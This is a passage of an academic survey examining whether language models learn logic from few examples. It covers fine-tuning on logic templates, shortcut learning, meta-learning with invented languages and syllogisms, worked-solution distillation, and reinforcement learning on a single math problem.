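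They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 successor to BERT, on increasing fractions of this data. It did very badly on all 17 kinds with 1% of the data, but got nearly everything right with 2%. If the percentages refer to the whole collection, 1% is about 3,600 examples (ten per template) and 2% is about 7,300 (twenty per template).

Twenty examples is close to the number of puzzles that the Sudoku participants practised on. But the test items came from the same 363 templates with different words in the blanks, so the experiment measured only transfer to new content. A model could pass by recognising each template and recalling its label. The sudden jump is also hard to interpret because the model went through its examples three or five times, so twice as many examples also meant about twice as many weight updates. Either the extra examples or the extra updates could have caused the improvement.

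Tarunesh and colleagues also used the same data to test transfer to new kinds of reasoning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on roughly 200,000 examples covering 16 of the 17 kinds, then tested it on the one left out. It still got almost all items of the familiar kinds right, but averaged only 65% on the missing kind. It scored 57% when the missing kind was reasoning with "and" and "or". Most items in the collection have one of two labels, so guessing between them would get about half right.

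Shortcuts may partly explain even the modest success on kinds of reasoning missing from the training examples. After training on a single other kind of reasoning, a RoBERTa-large model already trained on MultiNLI improved at arithmetic and counting by 13 points on average, even though the other templates contain almost nothing about numbers.

### Whether the data or the model is at fault

When a model does well on a standard test but fails on simple, targeted items, its training data may not have covered such items, or it may be unable to learn them. In 2019, Liu and colleagues proposed distinguishing these causes by fine-tuning the model on a small number of the items it failed and then testing it on others like them. Richardson and colleagues applied this method to logic in 2020.

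If the model quickly learns the new items and still does well on the standard test, the original data probably had a gap. If it keeps failing on the new items, the model or the training method is the more likely cause. If it learns the new items but gets worse at the standard test, habits that help on one set may hurt on the other.

On the LoNLI templates, RoBERTa-large scored 68.2% after fine-tuning on MultiNLI alone. After further training on 1% of the template data, it scored about 100% on 13 of the 17 kinds of reasoning. The exceptions were numbers, quantifiers, knowledge of categories, and implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating it. For the other 13 kinds, a gap in the training data seems to explain the earlier failures better than a limit of the model.

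Fine-tuning on a few examples can show that a model is able to pass such items, but not how it does so. A few template items may teach a shortcut that works only for those templates. Training on one kind of logic can also make a model worse at another. When Tarunesh and colleagues trained the MultiNLI version of RoBERTa-large on a separate synthetic collection of about 60,000 logic items, its accuracy on the LoNLI templates fell by 28 points for numbers and 30 points for time.

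### Analogies, with a human score for comparison

None of these results show how people would do on the same items. *Can Language Models Learn Analogical Reasoning?* (Petersen and van der Plas, 2023) includes a human score for comparison. Its task was analogy, which is closer to induction than to deduction because the learner has to work out how two words are related and then find the same relation in another pair, as in "tarantula is to spider as bee is to insect".

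BERT represents each word as a list of numbers, so one word can be subtracted from another. Training adjusted the weights to make the difference between "tarantula" and "spider" point in the same direction as the difference between "bee" and "insect". For false analogies, it pushed the two directions apart. The dataset contained 4,930 analogies, half of them false, and each training run used nine-tenths of it. Each run made three passes through its examples in batches of 32, adjusting the weights a little over 400 times.

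The final test used analogies that psychologists had given to American college students. Each had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, such as "insect" and "hive", so guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 53% before training and 69% afterwards, while the students scored about 84%.

Petersen and van der Plas conclude that models can learn analogies from a fairly small amount of data, but their own comparisons weaken that conclusion. Fine-tuning only brought BERT to the level of FastText, an older and simpler set of word representations that scored 70% on the same test with no training on analogies. About 63% of the training data also came from one collection that reuses the same words in many analogies, and the trained model labelled 82% of new items from that collection correctly. On analogies from a college entrance exam and an English-learning website, it labelled 56% to 59% correctly,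 only slightly better than guessing.

### The same logic problems, sampled in two ways

In all these experiments, a failure could still come from missing data or from a model that is too small. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) ruled out both explanations in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They trained BERT on hundreds of thousands of very simple logic problems from a closed set, and proved that BERT has the capacity to solve every problem in the set.

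Every problem is about someone called Alice. The facts might include "Alice is tender", and the rules might include "If tender, then homely" and "If homely, then proud". The question is whether Alice is proud. The answer is "true" if the facts and rules prove it, as they do here in two steps, and "false" otherwise. The adjectives come from a fixed list of 150, and their meanings don't affect the answer. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, and each rule has one to three conditions. Solving a problem takes zero to six steps of reasoning.

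A simple procedure called forward chaining solves all of these problems. It starts with a list of the facts, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all on the list, and repeats until nothing new appears. It then checks whether the list contains the adjective in the question.

To prove that BERT could carry out this procedure, Zhang and colleagues worked out suitable weights by hand. The first layer of the network reads the problem, and each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. For each condition of each rule, the network checks whether the matching adjective has already been proved, and produces a number between 0.8 and 1 if it has and between 0 and 0.2 if it hasn't. Each rule has three slots for conditions, and unused slots count as true. The three numbers add up to at least 2.4 if all the conditions hold, and to at most 2.2 if any fails. The network marks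 the conclusion as proved if the sum is at least 2.4 and leaves it unproved if the sum is 2.3 or less, so it never makes a mistake. A 12-layer BERT with these weights solved every problem of up to ten steps.

The remaining question was whether training would find such weights. The researchers sampled problems using two methods, each of which could produce any problem in the set. Uniform random sampling was unsuitable because over 99.99% of the problems would then have had the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules.

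- **Rules first.** Choose how many adjectives, facts and rules to have, draw the facts and rules at random, and then work out the answer.
- **Answers first.** Decide at random which adjectives are true of Alice, and then draw facts and rules that agree with those decisions.

The researchers took 560,000 problems from each method, 80,000 for each number of steps, and divided them into training and test sets. BERT went through its training set 20 times. The table shows its accuracy on new problems.

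| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

BERT scored almost perfectly on problems from the source it was trained on, but often did little better than guessing on problems from the other. The correct procedure is the same for both, so a model that had learned it would have done well on both. Training on a mixture of the two sources produced high scores on both, but accuracy fell sharply again when the researchers slightly changed the answers-first method to allow more alternative proofs. On six-step problems generated this way, accuracy was 55.2%.

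Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. Given the results in the table, though, the model trained on rules-first problems may have learned something close to the right procedure for short chains, since it transferred almost perfectly to problems of up to two steps and got 96% at three. Zhang and colleagues reply that even on short problems from its own source the model never quite reached 100%, whereas a model following the procedure would.

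### One shortcut in numbers

BERT could do so well without the right procedure because problems of this sort contain shortcuts, such as the number of rules. Adding a rule can make new conclusions provable but never undoes a proof, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true".

In the rules-first data, the answer was "true" for 92.7% of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules. A learner could therefore count the rules, answer "true" without reading them, and usually be right. Among problems with 38 rules, the answer was "true" 49.9% of the time, so counting would not help.

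Removing this shortcut means discarding problems until both answers are equally common. Of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, about 170 have the answer "false". Keeping these and an equal number with the answer "true" leaves only about 340. In general, if a fraction p of the problems with some feature have the same answer, a balanced set keeps 2(1 − p) of them. To end up with as many problems as before, the researchers must generate

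1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many. For p = 0.927, that is about 7 times.

The researchers balanced the data for problems with up to 80 rules so that the number of rules was no longer linked to the answer, which meant generating about 5.6 million problems to keep 560,000. Training on the balanced data helped somewhat, raising accuracy on six-step answers-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. When they tested the original model on the balanced data, its six-step accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. Only that link had changed, so the original model must have been using it.

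Other shortcuts remain, and they are stronger in combination. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, the answer is "true" 90.8% of the time. This rises to 97.5% if the average rule size falls within a narrow range, and to 99.1% if there are also exactly 58 rules. By the formula above, balancing these three groups would require generating 5.5, 20 and 55.6 times as many problems. These figures cover only one combination of three features, and there may be countless other features that nobody has thought of.

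This shows that discarding problems is an impractical way to remove every shortcut, but another training method might still teach the procedure. BERT had to answer immediately, without writing down intermediate conclusions, and it learned only from the labels "true" and "false".

People take shortcuts too, as many of the Sudoku participants did. That experiment could at least be designed to stop people from finding the answer by counting digits, because the puzzle was small and the shortcut was known.

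### Training on one logic dataset and testing on another

If fine-tuning taught logic in general, a model trained on one collection of logic problems should do better on others. Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* with four collections. They used the set of problems about Alice; RuleTaker, which has similar problems with more varied rules; LogicNLI, which covers a wider range of logic and includes paradoxes; and FOLIO, which consists of about 1,000 training problems written by people.

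The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on one collection and then froze its weights. For each of the other collections, they trained only a small new component that turned the frozen model's output into an answer. If the fine-tuned model had acquired a general ability, this component should have been able to use it.

| RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on | FOLIO | LogicNLI | RuleTaker | Alice problems |
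|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.9% | 25.5% | 50.0% | 61.2% |
| LogicNLI | 36.6% | 68.0% | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| RuleTaker | 40.3% | 36.0% | 99.4% | 62.9% |
| Alice problems | 32.9% | 25.4% | 51.0% | 92.4% |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 35.3% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Training on the Alice problems did not improve results on the other three collections. Training on the others barely improved results on the Alice problems, although these use only a small part of the logic that LogicNLI covers. There was some transfer between LogicNLI and RuleTaker, most clearly the rise from 50% to 69% on RuleTaker, but training on the same collection used for testing worked far better.

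Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly learned features of particular datasets. As further evidence, they found that answers improved only in the network's last few layers, where earlier research had located task-specific processing. But freezing the weights is a demanding test, since a model might have learned something useful that only further fine-tuning would bring out. They also tested only one model in this way, and say they can't rule out that much larger models would behave differently.

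### Teaching parts of logic to newer models

Two studies from 2026 tried again with larger models and got different results. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, separated three skills that logic courses teach: translating a sentence into logical symbols, judging whether a conclusion follows, and building a countermodel. A countermodel is a small imaginary world in which the premises of an invalid argument are true and its conclusion is false. For example, a countermodel to "All raths are uffish, and Zindle is uffish, so Zindle is a rath" is a world with two uffish creatures, a rath and Zindle, who is not a rath.

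Someone who can translate sentences and build countermodels can, in principle, judge arguments. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on 100,000 examples of translation, 100,000 of countermodels, or both, and tested it on 300 new items for each skill.

| Fine-tuned on | Translating | Judging arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| 100,000 translations | 95.0% | 39.7% |
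| 100,000 countermodels | 4.3% | 32.0% |
| Both | 95.7% | 21.3% |

Training on countermodels also raised that skill from 0% to 23%. Neither kind of training clearly improved the model's ability to judge arguments. Accuracy on that task fell to 21.3% after training on both because the model often wrote long derivations and never chose an answer. Among the responses that chose one, accuracy hardly changed, at 37.7% before and 35.0% after. Rabern and colleagues compare the model to a student who has practised the two techniques but has never seen how they apply to an argument.

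They also tested larger models without extra training. GPT-4o judged 86.3% of arguments correctly but built only 10% of the countermodels. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to reason at length, scored above 95% on all three skills. A model can therefore acquire all three together, though the experiment does not show which part of o3's training was responsible.

Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, found more transfer from fewer problems. They trained two models of about 8 billion weights on symbolic puzzles with worked solutions. The deduction puzzles required choosing which variables in a logical formula should be true to make the whole formula true. The induction puzzles required finding the next number in a sequence, and the abduction puzzles, working back from a goal to the facts that would explain it.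 The training set had about 16,000 questions, 3,400 of them deductive, and stronger models wrote up to five solutions to each.

Training on deduction puzzles raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on new deduction puzzles by as much as 56 points. It also transferred best, with gains carrying over to at least one other kind of puzzle in 12 of 16 set-ups, which varied by model, training method and source of the solutions. Training on abduction puzzles transferred much less.

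Cao and colleagues then gave the 64 trained models five tests in ordinary language, including detective stories, factual claims from Twitter and Wikipedia, and FOLIO. They report gains of up to 14.6 points, the best of 320 results. On FOLIO, the test closest to pure deduction, 41 of the 64 models improved.

One example suggests that training on meaningless symbols may reduce belief bias. A FOLIO problem includes the false premise that Antarctica is located on the South Shetland Islands. The original Qwen3-8B corrected the premise using outside knowledge. After training on deduction, the model flagged that the premise might be wrong but still reasoned from it, as logic requires.

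The two studies differ in several ways that might explain their results. Rabern and colleagues used a smaller model and trained it to produce formulas and countermodels, while Cao and colleagues trained theirs on solutions that included the reasoning leading to the answer. Nobody has yet varied one of these factors while keeping the others the same.

### A thousand worked solutions

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked at how few worked solutions could turn an ordinary language model into one that reasons at length. They selected 1,000 questions for difficulty, variety and quality, each with a step-by-step solution by Google's Gemini. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

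The table compares the model before and after this training, along with a similar model that DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 solutions. AIME is an American mathematics competition, MATH is a set of competition-style problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Before | After 1,000 solutions | DeepSeek's model, 800,000 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
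| MATH | 84.0% | 92.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA | 49.0% | 59.6% | 62.1% |

The largest gain was on AIME 2024, a test of only 30 problems, where the model went from 8 correct answers to 15. These subjects involve a good deal of deduction, but also knowledge that a logic puzzle doesn't need.

Yang argues in the dissertation that fine-tuning did not teach the model to reason, but only to write out reasoning it could already do after pretraining on trillions of tokens. Some good evidence supports this. About half of the 1,000 solutions had wrong answers, so the model was probably learning a way of working more than correct answers. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples gave no substantial gain over the selected 1,000. The model also improved with no further training when the researchers made it think for longer. They added the word "Wait" each time it tried to finish, and its AIME score rose from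 50% to 57%.

Results from Cao and colleagues fit the idea that the way of working shown in training examples matters more than whether the answers are correct. They didn't remove incorrect solutions from their training data, and one of the models that wrote the solutions solved only 33% of the deduction puzzles in their test. Training on its solutions still gave the best average scores on the ordinary-language tests, but solutions from a more accurate model worked better on the symbolic puzzles.

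The evidence is weaker on where the latent ability came from. The starting model was an "Instruct" version, which had already been trained further after pretraining, so the experiment can't separate the contributions of the two stages. A solution with a wrong final answer may also contain many correct steps that the model could have learned from.

More or better solutions may teach something extra, since DeepSeek's model did far better on AIME. Yang leaves open whether 1,000 examples could match that result. The successor to s1 kept the training set small but, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), replaced Gemini's solutions with ones from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason largely through rewards for correct answers.

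Whether an ability is latent also depends on the model and the skill. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy at translating sentences into symbols rose from 8% to 95% after a single pass through 100,000 examples. After training on the same number of countermodel examples, it still failed at that task more than three-quarters of the time.

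## Training a model to learn from examples

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to answer one kind of question. Meta-learning trains it to learn from examples by giving it many small learning problems, each with a few solved examples and a new question. In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) attribute meta-learning's successes to training that rewards the network for a particular skill and gives it many chances to practise that skill.

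### The objective and one training episode

Let x be a question and y its correct answer. Ordinary fine-tuning looks for the weights that make this sum as large as possible over the training set:

sum of log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer after reading the question. Meta-learning instead maximises

average over episodes of log p(y | x, S)

An episode is one small learning problem. It includes a set of solved examples, S, called study examples, which the model reads together with the question.

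Suppose an episode uses an invented language. The study examples show that "dax" means red, "lug" means blue, "zup" means yellow, "dax fep" means red red red, and "lug fep" means blue blue blue. The question is what "zup fep" means. Training then adjusts the weights to make "yellow yellow yellow" more probable, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

In the next episode, "fep" might be a colour and "dax" might mean "swap the colours on either side", so remembering that "fep" triples a colour no longer helps. To do well across episodes, the model has to work out the meanings from the study examples. With ordinary fine-tuning on a single invented language, it could memorise the meanings.

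After training, the model handles each new problem by in-context learning, with its weights fixed. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, contrast this with model-agnostic meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that can be adapted to a new task with a little more training. That method can add new words to a network's vocabulary, while a small network with fixed weights can handle only the words and symbols that appeared in its training.

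### Fourteen instructions in an invented language

The language in the example above comes from *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (Lake, Linzen and Baroni, 2019), which taught it to 30 adults recruited online and analysed the answers of the 25 who passed attention checks. Four words stood for colours, and the other three were functions. One tripled a colour, one put a colour on both sides of another, and one swapped whatever stood on either side of it.

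Participants saw two demonstrations of each function and had to reproduce them, with corrections, before going on to new instructions. The demonstrations stayed on the screen, so the test did not depend on memory. One colour word appeared only by itself in the demonstrations, but it appeared in every test instruction.

Participants gave exactly the right sequence of colours for 84.3% of instructions that used one function, or 72.0% if the excluded participants are counted. They were right on 76.0% of instructions that combined functions, and on 72.5% of instructions longer than any they had studied, which required three functions instead of two. About a quarter of their errors came from translating word by word, as if every word were a colour.

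Lake and colleagues also trained recurrent neural networks, an older design for processing sequences, on the same 14 study instructions. After about 700 passes through the instructions, no network got more than 2.5% of the test instructions right. The networks started with no knowledge, while the adults already knew that one word can modify another.

### A network with 100,000 practice languages

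Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, then trained a network to learn from examples. The network was a transformer, the design behind current language models, with only 1.4 million weights. It went through 100,000 training episodes 50 times. Each episode had its own randomly generated language, and none used the test language.

Given the same 14 study instructions, the network answered correctly 82.4% of the time on average, and people 80.7%. On longer sequences, the network scored 77.8% and people 72.5%. The network's scores come from sampling its answers according to their probabilities. When it always gave its most probable answer, the best of the ten training runs got every instruction right.

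The similarity between the two averages is less informative than it looks, because Lake and Baroni trained the network to make human mistakes. In some training episodes, they replaced the correct answer with a typical human error, about as often as people had made such errors. The perfect score is better evidence that the network could infer the meanings of the words.

The method also worked on two existing tests of whether networks can use a new word in new combinations. In one part of SCAN, a set of simple commands such as "walk twice", the training data shows what "jump" means but never combines it with other words. Networks trained in the ordinary way got 99.27% of the commands that did combine it wrong, while meta-learned networks got 0.22% wrong. But on the parts of these tests that required longer outputs or new sentence structures, the meta-learned networks got everything wrong. Lake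 and Baroni conclude that the method works when the new learning problem resembles the practice problems, even if the question is unlike the study examples.

### How far the skill extends

Lake and Baroni presented their results as answering a 1988 argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", and Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that nothing about neural networks explains why these abilities should go together. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that even a network that behaved perfectly would not explain this, and that the trained network does not behave perfectly.

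They tested the version trained only on correct answers, using the original study examples with 100 randomly generated questions. For each question, they tried every assignment of words to colours, which should make no difference. The network was always right on 51 questions, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

The network had difficulty with a question of the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", with English words in place of the invented ones. The answer is blue blue blue red blue red. The network gave this answer 46% of the time, or 64% when the study examples came in a random order. In the original order, its accuracy was 62% when the colour shown only on its own was green, and 16% when it was yellow.

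Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the rules themselves, which comes closer to testing a new form. In training, every function had produced two to eight colours. The network could learn a new word that repeated a colour two to eight times, though less reliably towards eight, but not one that repeated it nine times or left it unchanged. A new network trained without any rules of length four could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though its training included lengths three and five.

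*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) examined the 200 languages that the original researchers had set aside to check the network during training. If the names of the words and colours are ignored, 179 of them used a combination of functions that had already occurred in the training languages. A network could do well on these by recognising a familiar combination and working out which word was which. In the language where it did worst, the network was right 41% of the time and confused "twice" with "thrice".

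Nobody has tested people on these variations, and a fair comparison would require it, since people also got about a fifth of the original questions wrong. Still, it is hard to believe that an adult who can learn "three times" and "five times" from examples could not learn "four times".

### Seven kinds of syllogism

Bertolazzi, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues (2025) applied the method to deduction in *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning*. They used an extended form of syllogistic logic, in which arguments can have many premises. Every valid argument in this logic without unnecessary premises belongs to one of seven types.

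| Type | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All a are b; all c are d; some a are not d | Some b are not c |
| 2 | All a are b, by way of a chain | All a are b |
| 3 | All a are b; all c are d; all a are e; no d are e | Some b are not c |
| 4 | All a are b; all a are c | Some b are c |
| 5 | All a are b; all c are d; all e are f; some a are e; no d are f | Some b are not c |
| 6 | All a are b; all c are d; no b are d | No a are c |
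| 7 | All a are b; all c are d; some a are c | Some b are d |

These rules assume that every category has at least one member. Any "all" premise can be a chain, so "all a are b" might take five statements to establish. An argument's length, the number of "all" statements it uses, ranged from 0 to 19. The argument about wugs and daxes is a short one of type 6.

The model reads a list of 26 to 38 statements about invented categories and a conclusion that always follows from them. It must write out the smallest set of statements from the list that proves the conclusion. The researchers built the lists so that each conclusion has only one such set, and a single missing or unnecessary statement makes an answer wrong.

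For example, one list has 30 statements about 27 categories, numbered here instead of named. The conclusion is that some 3s are not 16s. All 2s are 3s, and a chain of seven statements implies that all 2s are 12s. Two more statements together imply that all 16s are 20s, and another is that no 20s are 12s. So the 2s are 3s that are not 16s. This type 3 proof uses 11 of the 30 statements.

In each meta-learning episode, the model read a list of statements, three study examples and a new conclusion. Each study example paired another conclusion from the same list with its correct premises, and all three conclusions were of the same type as the new one. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same problems without the study examples. It went through the data four times, while meta-learning went through it once, because each episode contained four problems.

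### New premises and new lengths

Bertolazzi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. Before this training, even the largest solved only 11% of the problems when given three examples. The full training set had 97,000 problems, 1,000 for each combination of type and length. For the length tests, the researchers left the five longest or the five shortest lengths of each type out of training and tested the models on those. The table gives accuracy after meta-learning, then after ordinary fine-tuning.

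| Test | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New premises, familiar lengths | 93.1% / 85.6% | 96.2% / 93.0% | 98.1% / 95.8% |
| The same, with 100 training problems per type and length | 76.7% / 55.1% | 84.7% / 66.5% | 88.0% / 68.5% |
| Trained on shorter proofs, tested on longer | 76.4% / 63.5% | 87.6% / 76.8% | 90.0% / 80.8% |
| Trained on longer proofs, tested on shorter | 70.9% / 56.7% | 77.2% / 71.9% | 76.2% / 71.1% |

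Meta-learning did better in every case, and its advantage was largest when training data was scarce. Part of that advantage came from having examples at test time. The table shows the ordinary models without study examples. When the ordinary 7-billion-weight model trained on 100 problems per type and length could see study examples, it scored 74.7%, which reduced the gap from 19 points to 13. When the same model had trained on the full data for longer proofs, study examples raised its score on shorter ones to 73.9%, too close to meta-learning's 76.2% to show a clear difference.

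Shorter proofs were harder than longer ones for models that had not trained on them. When models trained on short proofs failed on long ones, they usually left out a step. Models trained on long proofs more often added statements that the short proof didn't need.

In these length tests, the study examples had lengths from the training range. When their lengths came from the tested range instead, the largest model's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 96.8% on longer proofs and from 76.2% to 83.4% on shorter ones. The smallest model improved from 76.4% to 91.8% on longer proofs but hardly at all on shorter ones. So the models were using the study examples, at least to judge how long a proof should be.

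Changing the words tested how well the models handled new content. Replacing the invented words with other invented words made almost no difference. Replacing them with symbols such as "X2435" lowered the largest model's accuracy to 86.9% after meta-learning and to 57.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model reached 74.3% if it also saw study examples.

### What the three examples teach

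Nobody could know what "fep" means in the invented languages without the study examples, but anyone who knows logic can do the syllogism task without them, because the list of statements and the conclusion determine the answer. The model had also practised all seven types thousands of times, so it may have learned the seven rules during training and used the three examples only to identify which rule applied.

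Results from larger models support the idea that examples can clarify this task without teaching logic. Bertolazzi and colleagues gave the problems to two OpenAI models without fine-tuning: the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the January 2025 version of o3-mini, which reasons at length. GPT-4o scored 15.9% without examples and 39.8% with three, while o3-mini scored 68.0% and 88.5%. The fine-tuned 7-billion-weight model beat both models.

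But o3-mini's mistakes were mostly answers that contained the whole proof and a few extra statements. If these count as correct, its score is about 92% without examples and 98% with them. It could already find most of the proofs, and the examples mainly helped it leave out what it didn't need. We can therefore infer little about its logical ability from its loss to a small model, and both OpenAI models are now old. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* later tested 14 models on a different task, judging whether syllogisms are valid, and six scored above 95%.

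Although a new problem comes with only three examples, the model learned to use them by training on 97,000 problems, or 9,700 in the smaller version. Such quantities are common in this kind of work. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) reports an average of 100 million tokens of training data for ordinary fine-tuning of its GPT models on a similar task.

The experiment tested new content and new lengths but not new forms, since every type of inference in the test had also appeared in training. Testing new forms would mean training a model on six types and checking whether three examples were enough to teach it the seventh. Bertolazzi and colleagues leave a related question to future work, which is whether examples of one type help with another.

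### Rules and tasks that were not in the training

Two studies from 2026 come closer to such a test, though neither involves learning a new form of deduction. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (Phua, 2026) trained a network to find logical rules in tables of yes-or-no data. From patients' symptoms and diagnoses, for example, it might produce the rule "fever and cough, or chills and body aches, means flu". The network learned from millions of randomly generated rules and then found rules in real datasets without further training.

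This works because the network ignores the names of the features and describes each one by statistics, such as how often it is true when the answer is "yes" and how often when the answer is "no". To discourage statistical shortcuts, Phua added false clues to the training data that pointed to the right answer in one half of the examples and to the wrong answer in the other. The rules for a new dataset can be new to the network, but they always consist of alternatives joined by "or", each made up of conditions joined by "and". The network learns to induce rules in that format but does not learn a new way of drawing conclusions from them.

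In *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, to read a few solved examples and write down a general rule and a procedure. A second copy, whose weights never changed, used these instructions to answer a new question. The first copy could not see the question, so it could not tailor the rule to it. The first copy received a reward when its instructions led to a correct answer. They tested this method on new tasks.

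On held-out tasks from BIG-Bench, a broad collection of language-model tests, training the model to write a rule first raised accuracy from 53.3% with ordinary prompting to 63.0%. Asking the model to write a rule first without this training lowered accuracy to 38.3%. The trained model also did better than a model with 32 billion weights that wrote rules without this training. Training the model to answer directly from examples, as in the syllogism experiment, reduced accuracy on the held-out tasks to 28.7%, so training a model to learn from examples can make it worse at tasks it was not trained on.

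The gain from writing rules was also fragile. Without a reward bonus for instructions that made the answering model more confident, accuracy fell to 53.7%, almost exactly where it started. Wang and colleagues report that removing one of three examples changed the trained model's rule much less than the untrained model's, and they take this as evidence that the rules captured what the examples had in common. But a model that paid little attention to its examples would show the same stability.

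Few of these tasks mainly test deduction. On ReClor, a set of logical reasoning questions from law and business school entrance tests, accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 86.6%, and the trained model scored 85.8% even without writing a rule first.

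## Reinforcement learning from one or a few problems

Fine-tuning and meta-learning both need a person or a stronger model to supply the target outputs. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs only a problem and its final answer. The model writes its own solutions and a program checks them, so the model can practice on one problem any number of times. In experiments reported in 2025, training some models on one math problem worked as well as training them on more than a thousand.

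### How the training loop works

In each training step, the model writes several solutions to the same problem. It picks each word at random according to its own probabilities, so the solutions differ. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. The training program then adjusts the weights so that solutions with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less probable.

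Most of the experiments below use a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each solution against the others in its group:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If seven are right, each right one scores only +0.4 and the wrong one −2.6. If all eight are right or all eight wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards, so the loop can only reinforce what the model already does some of the time.

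Training usually also caps how far one step can change a probability and adds a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Many researchers add an entropy bonus, which favours spreading probability over many possible next words, so that the model keeps trying different solutions.

### One problem about a circle

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. The single training problem that worked best was about a circle through the points (0, −4), (2, 0) and (3, −1). The line mx + y − 1 = 0 cuts this circle at two points 4 apart, and the task is to find m.

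The circle through the three points has centre (1, −2) and squared radius 5. Half the chord is 2, so the line is √(5 − 4) = 1 from the centre. Setting the distance formula, |m − 3| / √(m² + 1), equal to 1 gives m = 4/3. Before training, the model found this answer in 21.9% of its attempts.

Training on this problem alone raised the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including the circle problem, gave 73.6% and 35.9%.

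Another problem came close with an average of 35.0%, and the model could nearly solve it before training. The pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind's speed, and an 8-mile-an-hour wind exerts 4 pounds on 2 square feet. The task is to find the speed of a wind that exerts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The constant of proportionality is 1/256, so the cube of the speed is 2,048 and the speed is about 12.7. The untrained model usually got as far as the cube root, and 58% of its answers were 12.7.

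The official answer in the dataset was 12.8, though, so the program rewarded only that answer, which the model wrote 6% of the time. When Wang and colleagues corrected the label to 12.7, the result hardly changed. When they changed it to 4, a wrong answer that the model could learn to give, MATH500 accuracy reached only 57.0%. When they used a number that the model would never guess, accuracy reached 64.4%. So the rewards affect what the model learns, and rewarding a bad solution does more harm than rewarding nothing.

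The model's test scores also kept rising long after it had mastered its one problem. On the circle problem, training accuracy neared 100% within 100 steps, but the average test score rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. By the scoring formula, a model that is always right should stop learning. The researchers attribute the continued learning to the entropy bonus, which kept the model trying new approaches, some of which failed, and to the large negative score that a rare failure gets in a group of successes. Late in training, the model's solutions to the sail problem mixed correct working with gibberish in several languages, but its solutions to test problems remained readable and accurate.

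Other models gained different amounts. The table gives the average over the six tests before training, after training on the sail problem, and after training on all 1,209 problems.

| Model | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (not specialised) | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% |
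| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6% | 37.1% | 38.2% |

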